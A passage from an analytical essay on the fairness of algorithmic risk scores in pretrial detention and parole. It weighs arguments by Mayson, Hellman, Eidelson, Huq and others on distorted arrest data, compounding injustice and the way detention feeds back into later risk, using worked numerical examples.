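Mayson thinks that option is sometimes the only acceptable one. She holds that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such risks "cannot justify state coercion". Her objection applies equally to predictions by judges and by tools, and she allows that the answer may vary by type of crime.

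Her reasoning fits the defence well. When the state detains someone who has not been convicted, its justification is the harm it expects to prevent. Evidence about a different event does not support that justification if the link between the event and the harm depends on how heavily police patrol the person's neighbourhood.

Taken strictly, though, her rule might forbid almost all preventive detention, because no record of crime is free of distortion. It needs a limit on how much distortion to allow. One possibility is to check whether the decision would change under any plausible assumption about policing, a check Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend for developers choosing what information to include. Suppose a court detains people whose risk of offending is above 35%, and knows only that police arrest between 40% and 60% of offenders in any group.

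| Arrest score | Possible risk of offending | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% to 30% | release |
| 18% | 30% to 45% | depends on policing |
| 24% | 40% to 60% | detain |

The court cannot say whether the person with a score of 18% has a risk above its threshold, so on Mayson's view it should not detain them. The range has to come from evidence, which may not exist. If the court could not rule out that police arrested 80% of offenders, a score of 24% might mean a risk of only 30%, and the court could not justify detaining the person with that score either.

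Mayson's rule does not apply to a hospital that uses a distorted score to offer extra care, because the hospital coerces nobody. Abandoning the score might leave everyone worse off. But patients whom the score wrongly ranks lower still have a complaint if a better target for prediction is available.

### The premise that fails

The first two premises of the defence survive these objections. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike, and if a decision is meant to prevent harm, the relevant similarity may still be the risk of that harm. The third premise, that people with the same estimated risk should receive the same score and decision, fails if "estimated risk" means whatever a tool predicts. People in group C with an arrest score of 12% do not pose the same risk of crime as people in group D with that score, so the principle of treating like cases alike is a reason to treat them differently.

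The fourth premise also fails, because it attributes unequal error rates to a difference in risk, and C and D have very different error rates despite having the same risks. The gap cannot be excused as a byproduct of equal treatment, because the court has not treated equal risks equally. An agency that relies on the defence therefore needs evidence from outside its own records that its target variable reflects the relevant harm equally well in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues could look for that evidence in blood tests and diagnoses, but a court whose only record of crime is arrests cannot make the same check.

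## When group differences in risk are real but come from injustice

Suppose the records are accurate and two groups really differ in risk, but only because one suffered an injustice. In an example from Hellman, leaving school early predicts reoffending, and black people are more likely to have left early because their schools were worse. A court that applies the same risk threshold to everyone treats equal risks equally, but it will detain some people who would have been below the threshold if they had gone to a decent school. Whether this is fair depends on whether the cause of a risk matters as well as its size.

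### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman believes that everyone has a duty not to compound injustice. On her account, as Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, someone compounds an injustice when they both add to the harm a victim has suffered and take the wrong or its effects as their reason for doing so.

In Hellman's main case, she supposes that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, so a parole board that wants accurate estimates counts childhood abuse as a risk factor. A prisoner denied parole for this reason suffered the abuse and now stays in prison because of it. In a similar case, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner abused her and past abuse predicts an earlier death.

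A person compounds an injustice only if they add to its harm and do so because of the injustice or its effects. An entrepreneur who opens a shop near a competitor struggling after a robbery adds to the harm the robbery did, but compounds the injustice only if they chose to open now because of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

The duty is one reason among others, and stronger reasons can outweigh it. A small extension of the earlier detention formula shows how this might work. Suppose a needless detention costs 1 and a missed offence costs 2, which makes the threshold 33%. Let w be the extra moral cost of holding a prisoner because of a wrong he suffered. For a prisoner with risk r, the expected cost of detention is (1 − r) + w and the expected cost of release is 2r, so the board should detain only if:

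r > (1 + w)/3

If w is 0.3, the threshold for abuse victims rises to 43%. A victim with a 40% risk then goes free, while a prisoner with the same risk who was not abused does not. This contradicts the defence's second premise, that people with the same risk are alike. A victim with a 50% risk still stays in prison.

Leaving abuse out of the model is a cruder way to respect the duty, and it can backfire. Suppose that 50 of 100 prisoners are abuse victims with a 40% risk and the other 50 have a 20% risk. Without the information about abuse, everyone scores 30%. At a threshold of 33%, the board releases all 100, including the victims. But at a threshold of 25%, it releases nobody, whereas with the information it would have released the 50 lower-risk prisoners and still held the victims.

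### Eidelson's criticism

Eidelson, a legal scholar, agrees that accurate decisions can be morally troubling but doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks Hellman's cases seem wrong for other reasons. One is that the insurer makes badly off people worse off. That would be a reason against the higher premium even if nobody had wronged them, as with a woman whose illness shortened her life expectancy.

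Another concern is what the action expresses. An insurer that treats domestic abuse as merely a pricing variable seems to tolerate the abuse. Eidelson imagines a decision-maker who turns down a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about black candidates. The immigrant has suffered little racial injustice, so the decision does not compound past injustice against her. He argues that it still makes us uneasy because the decision-maker seems to accept the injustice that made the generalisation true.

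Eidelson then changes the parole case to remove this second concern. The board now uses a personality test that measures a tendency to violence. Child abuse affected one prisoner's result, but the trait would predict violence even in a world without such abuse, and the board does not care where the trait came from. Eidelson thinks the board owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances and equally dangerous.

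If he is right, the duty has little bearing on most risk scores, because criminal history would predict reoffending, and work history would predict job performance, even in a just society. According to Eidelson, Hellman still thinks it is wrong to use an injustice's effects against its victim, whatever the action expresses, and suggests that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson's example is less convincing when the decision-maker is also the wrongdoer. If the prisoner had been abused in a state children's home, the state could hardly claim that the source of his risk was none of its concern.

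*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test that would often divide cases the same way Eidelson does. Under this test, using a piece of evidence to punish someone is more objectionable if the evidence would not still be informative in nearby possible worlds without the injustice. The personality test would pass, but a neighbourhood that predicts crime only because of past segregation would fail.

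The philosopher Renée Jorgensen offers a stricter rule for law enforcement: people should be able to anticipate which facts officials will use to predict crime, and to keep those facts from applying to them through their own choices. This rules out treating signs of an unjust distribution, or traits nobody chose, as evidence of law-breaking. The rule might allow the use of a past conviction, but it would exclude childhood abuse and the personality trait that the abuse caused. A court that followed it would lose some accuracy, since unchosen facts often predict crime.

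### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own objection to accurate scores is about their future effects. He calls inequality "patterned" when it follows visible lines such as race or gender, and argues that patterned inequality does more damage than the same amount of inequality spread at random. Employers learn to treat race as a sign of skill, so black applicants expect rejection and have less reason to train, and the difference in skills persists. Because neighbourhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's setback also reduces the opportunities of others nearby. When a stigmatised group does badly, the rest of society tends to accept this as normal.

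Accurate predictions reproduce the inequality, because disadvantage makes good outcomes less likely. Eidelson points out that the problem would remain even if an omniscient employer picked the people who would do best. It would also remain if the inequality had arisen innocently. His objection therefore doesn't depend on showing that the decision wronged any particular person, whereas Hellman's does.

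The case for changing a risk score to reduce patterned inequality depends on the consequences, which can favour the original score. Eidelson gives the example of a bank whose accurate criteria exclude most black applicants. If the bank relaxed them, many of the new borrowers might default and lose their homes, leaving them worse off than if they had never borrowed. Concern about patterned inequality would then favour the stricter criteria. Detention involves the same uncertainty. Releasing more people from a disadvantaged group could preserve jobs and families, or it could expose their neighbours to more crime, and an agency would need evidence about which effect was larger.

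### What the score is supposed to measure

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that disagreements about fairness often come from unstated assumptions about the data. They distinguish the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision (the construct space) from the recorded facts that stand in for those qualities (the observed space). A college might want applicants with grit, for example, but have only a survey that tries to measure it. They define a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions.

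Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who wants to show that a procedure is fair has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews:

- "What you see is what you get": the records match the underlying qualities almost exactly, so treating people with similar records alike is fair.
- "We're all equal": the groups have similar underlying qualities, so a difference between their records is a sign of bias.

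*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies two worldviews to reoffending. Under the first, recorded reoffending equals true reoffending. Under the second, true reoffending is equally common in every group, whatever the records show. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that someone who accepts the data as accurate can choose a measure such as equal calibration, which permits different results for groups with different base rates.

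Data can be accurate about what people are like now without showing what they could have become, so accuracy alone does not settle the matter in favour of the first worldview. Friedler and colleagues ask at what point in a person's life a college should measure ability. Two groups might differ at 18 but not at birth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) mentions a version of the second worldview in which people are equal in potential.

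Whether potential or present risk matters depends on the decision. A university can reasonably look for potential, because it will spend years teaching the people it admits. A court that detains someone to prevent a crime in the next few months needs to know that person's present risk. Equal potential between groups does not make the court's score inaccurate, though it is a good reason to ask why the potential was lost.

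### Models that predict less well for disadvantaged people

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a prediction can be unjust in itself, apart from any decision based on it, and that the engineers who build the model, not only policymakers, are responsible for that injustice. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a handout for a talk on their paper, Lazar places this view between two others. "Minimalists" want developers to focus on a model's performance and leave its social harms to policymakers. "Maximalists" want to build just societies, not only algorithms.

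The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Background injustice gives people a reason to care about this difference in accuracy that they would not have in a world without such injustice. Hedden's coin example therefore cannot refute the view, because the people in room B, for whom his score was less accurate, were there because of a lottery and not because of injustice.

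The PATTERN tool may be a real case. It ranks white prisoners by risk more accurately than it does black prisoners, and Hester and colleagues tried to repair the tool but did not narrow that gap. On Lazar and Stone's view, the gap would be unfair if developers could narrow it without making predictions about white prisoners unreasonably less accurate.

But a score could be equally accurate for both groups and still label far more people in one of them high risk, because injustice had raised that group's base rate. In a broader argument that covers this case, *Proceed with Caution* holds that officials must consider the social structures behind two cases when deciding whether they are alike, and should respond to information about structural injustice with caution. This directly challenges the defence's second premise, but a judge would still need to know how much weight to give a disadvantage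 such as a bad school.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders can answer that the cause of a risk makes no difference to the person who gets hurt. An assault injures the victim just as badly whether or not the attacker went to a decent school, and the victim usually had no part in the earlier wrong. In the example of 100 prisoners, releasing the 50 abuse victims spares 30 people a needless detention but leads to 20 more offences. If an offence is twice as bad as a needless detention, the offences outweigh the detentions by 40 to 30. Release would then be justified only if the duty not to compound injustice were strong enough to outweigh the difference, and the people harmed by the extra offences would suffer as a result.

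The victims may belong to the same disadvantaged group as the offenders. Figures from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which Hellman cites, partly support this. From 2012 to 2015, the offender and the victim were of the same race or ethnicity in 51% of non-fatal violent victimisations. Most black and white murder victims are killed by someone of their own race. The argument is therefore strong for murder, but for other violence about half of the harm is between people of different groups.

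Another reply is that a score is the wrong place to repair an injustice. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror of the past, and argues that distorting the reflection does not change what it reflects. If a developer subtracts points from people who went to bad schools, the scores no longer show how much damage those schools did. The adjustment also helps only people who come before a court, and not former pupils who were never arrested but may have suffered just as much.

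Some critics of accurate scores can accept this. Eidelson cites work by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that someone who cares about the make-up of the selected group should leave the estimates alone and change how they use them, for instance by setting different thresholds. The dispute is then only about the decision, where the defenders' reply is weaker because detention adds to a person's disadvantages in a way that an accurate estimate does not. And if the government never provides the better schools it should have, telling people in the worse schools that a court is the wrong place to seek a remedy does little to help them.

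### Huq's test of net burden

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) proposes judging an algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification, particularly the net burden it places on a racial minority. The net burden is the harm to everyone the algorithm affects, including people who would have offended, minus the benefits, including crimes prevented against other members of the minority.

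In the worked example, suppose a court detains the 600 people in group A with a 60% risk and so prevents 360 offences. Each detention does 1 unit of harm, whether or not the person would have offended, and each offence does 2. For society as a whole, the policy prevents 720 units of harm and causes 600, so it is worthwhile. But if only half of the victims would have come from group A, the policy prevents 360 units of harm to A and causes 600. A would benefit overall only if more than 83% of the victims would have come from A.

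The defenders' point about victims in the same group therefore matters a great deal under this test. But the test leaves out any benefit to victims from other groups, and a legislature would have to explain to those victims why their injuries did not count.

Hellman objects that Huq has changed the question. She asks whether black people who receive scores are treated fairly compared with white people who receive them, while Huq compares how black and white people fare overall, whether or not they receive scores. Her example of the exam that wrongly gave many well-prepared men a C was meant to show that gains to other members of a group cannot settle her question. A legislature deciding whether to adopt a tool still needs to answer Huq's question, though a defendant who complains about his own score is raising Hellman's.

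### Meeting high risk with support

Mayson would keep the single-threshold score and change what officials do with it. She argues that punishment can be justified by blame, which is a judgement about a person's past choices, but not by risk, which is only the probability of a future event. A victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. A response to risk should therefore do as little harm as possible overall, including harm to the risky person. Because arrests and some kinds of crime are most common in disadvantaged communities, Mayson argues that restraining risky people mostly adds to existing disadvantage.

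She wants officials to start by asking what the person needs, such as housing, training, medical treatment or the return of a suspended driving licence. They could still detain the few people who pose an acute threat. They could also punish people for past crimes, because punishment has purposes besides managing risk.

Which group the errors disadvantage depends on what the label leads to. In the worked example, 240 people in A and 120 in B are labelled high-risk but do not have the outcome. If the label leads to jail, these people are jailed needlessly, and the burden falls mainly on A. If it leads to an offer of help, they receive help they may not have needed, and the people with a complaint are those who needed help but were not offered it, 80 in A and 140 in B. The false negative rate is 18% in A and 44% in B, so a support programme using the same labels would put B at a disadvantage.

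This holds only if the support is genuine. A programme that sends people back to jail for missing appointments still burdens those it selects by mistake. Mayson reports that "focused deterrence", policing that combines offers of help with threats of harsher punishment, has tended to deliver the threats without the help.

One of her examples is a federal court programme in eastern Pennsylvania, where she had volunteered, for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask participants about their difficulties, and a team helps them find housing, jobs and treatment. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enrol. Part of this difference may arise because people who enrol are more motivated than those who don't.

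Mayson also suggests using risk tools to identify areas that need investment in schools, jobs and housing, which would not require scoring individuals. She cites research by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey and colleagues, who estimated that ten more community non-profits per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9% and the violent crime rate by 6%. Hellman agrees that milder consequences make unequal errors less unfair, but expects them to be hard to achieve and notes that employers and lenders would need different remedies.

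Ben Green argues for substantive fairness over formal fairness, which means judging a tool by the social conditions around it as well as by how it treats people at the moment of decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Lily Hu have written that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". On this view, the impossibility theorem is still true but concerns only what an agency can achieve with the labels. If an agency offers help instead of jail, the error rates remain unequal, but their effect on people changes.

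Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, takes the opposite approach to Mayson and would lower black defendants' risk scores. Zhang draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, in which people are equal when they can relate to one another as equals and take full part in a democracy, which requires certain basic capabilities. Zhang argues that in an unjust society, decisions based on pretrial scores can particularly harm black communities' access to these capabilities.

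If that is right, it is a reason to require a higher risk before detaining someone who would suffer more from detention, as Long also argues, but not to report a lower risk than the evidence supports. Lowering every black defendant's score would also help wealthy black defendants and do nothing for poor white ones.

### When detention raises later risk

Detention can cause people to lose their jobs and homes, and may make them more likely to offend after release. If so, courts help to create the base rates that later justify detaining more people, even though a risk estimate is usually treated as a fact that exists before the decision.

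There is some evidence of this effect. Mayson cites a study she wrote with Paul Heaton and Megan Stevenson. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017) examined people charged with minor offences in Harris County, Texas, and found that detention made new criminal charges more likely within 18 months of the bail hearing. Zhang describes two other studies with similar results. In 2013, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation found that low- and moderate-risk defendants detained for even a few days had higher rates of new criminal activity, both before trial and years later. A 2018 study followed defendants for two years after arrest and found that those detained for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, after allowing for their initial risk.

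Such comparisons can mislead if judges detained people for reasons missing from the records. People also can't commit crimes in the community while detained, so detention could increase later offending without increasing the total. Still, these findings suggest that detention can raise a person's risk as well as contain it.

The effect could also make a useless tool look accurate. Suppose that 1,000 defendants each have a 30% chance of a later arrest, and a tool randomly labels 500 of them high risk. The court detains those 500 for a few weeks, which raises their chance of arrest after release to 40%. Researchers would later find 200 arrests among the people labelled high risk and 150 among the rest, and might conclude that the tool worked. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen warn of this problem in *Making a Murderer*. Scores influence sentences, sentences influence later crime, and researchers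 who check a tool against ordinary records may not notice this influence.

The effect can widen an existing gap between groups. In the worked example, suppose the court detains everyone labelled high risk, and detention adds 10 percentage points to each person's later risk. Then 60 more people in A and 30 more in B would have the outcome. The base rate would rise from 44% to 50% in A and from 32% to 35% in B, so the gap would grow from 12 points to 15. A developer who trained the next tool on these records would correctly find that A's members had become riskier, but the court's detentions would have caused part of the gap.

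A defender can include this harm in the decision while keeping one threshold for everyone. If detention raises anyone's later risk by 10 percentage points and an offence has a weight of 2, each detention adds 0.2 in expected harm. Under the formula above, the threshold then rises from 33% to 40%, and the court releases some people whose later risk detention would have raised.

That corrects future decisions but does nothing for people the court has already detained needlessly. If one of them is arrested again and scores higher as a result, the state is using the effects of its own mistake against him. Unlike Eidelson's parole board, which could deny any part in the abuse that made a prisoner dangerous, the court ordered the earlier detention itself.
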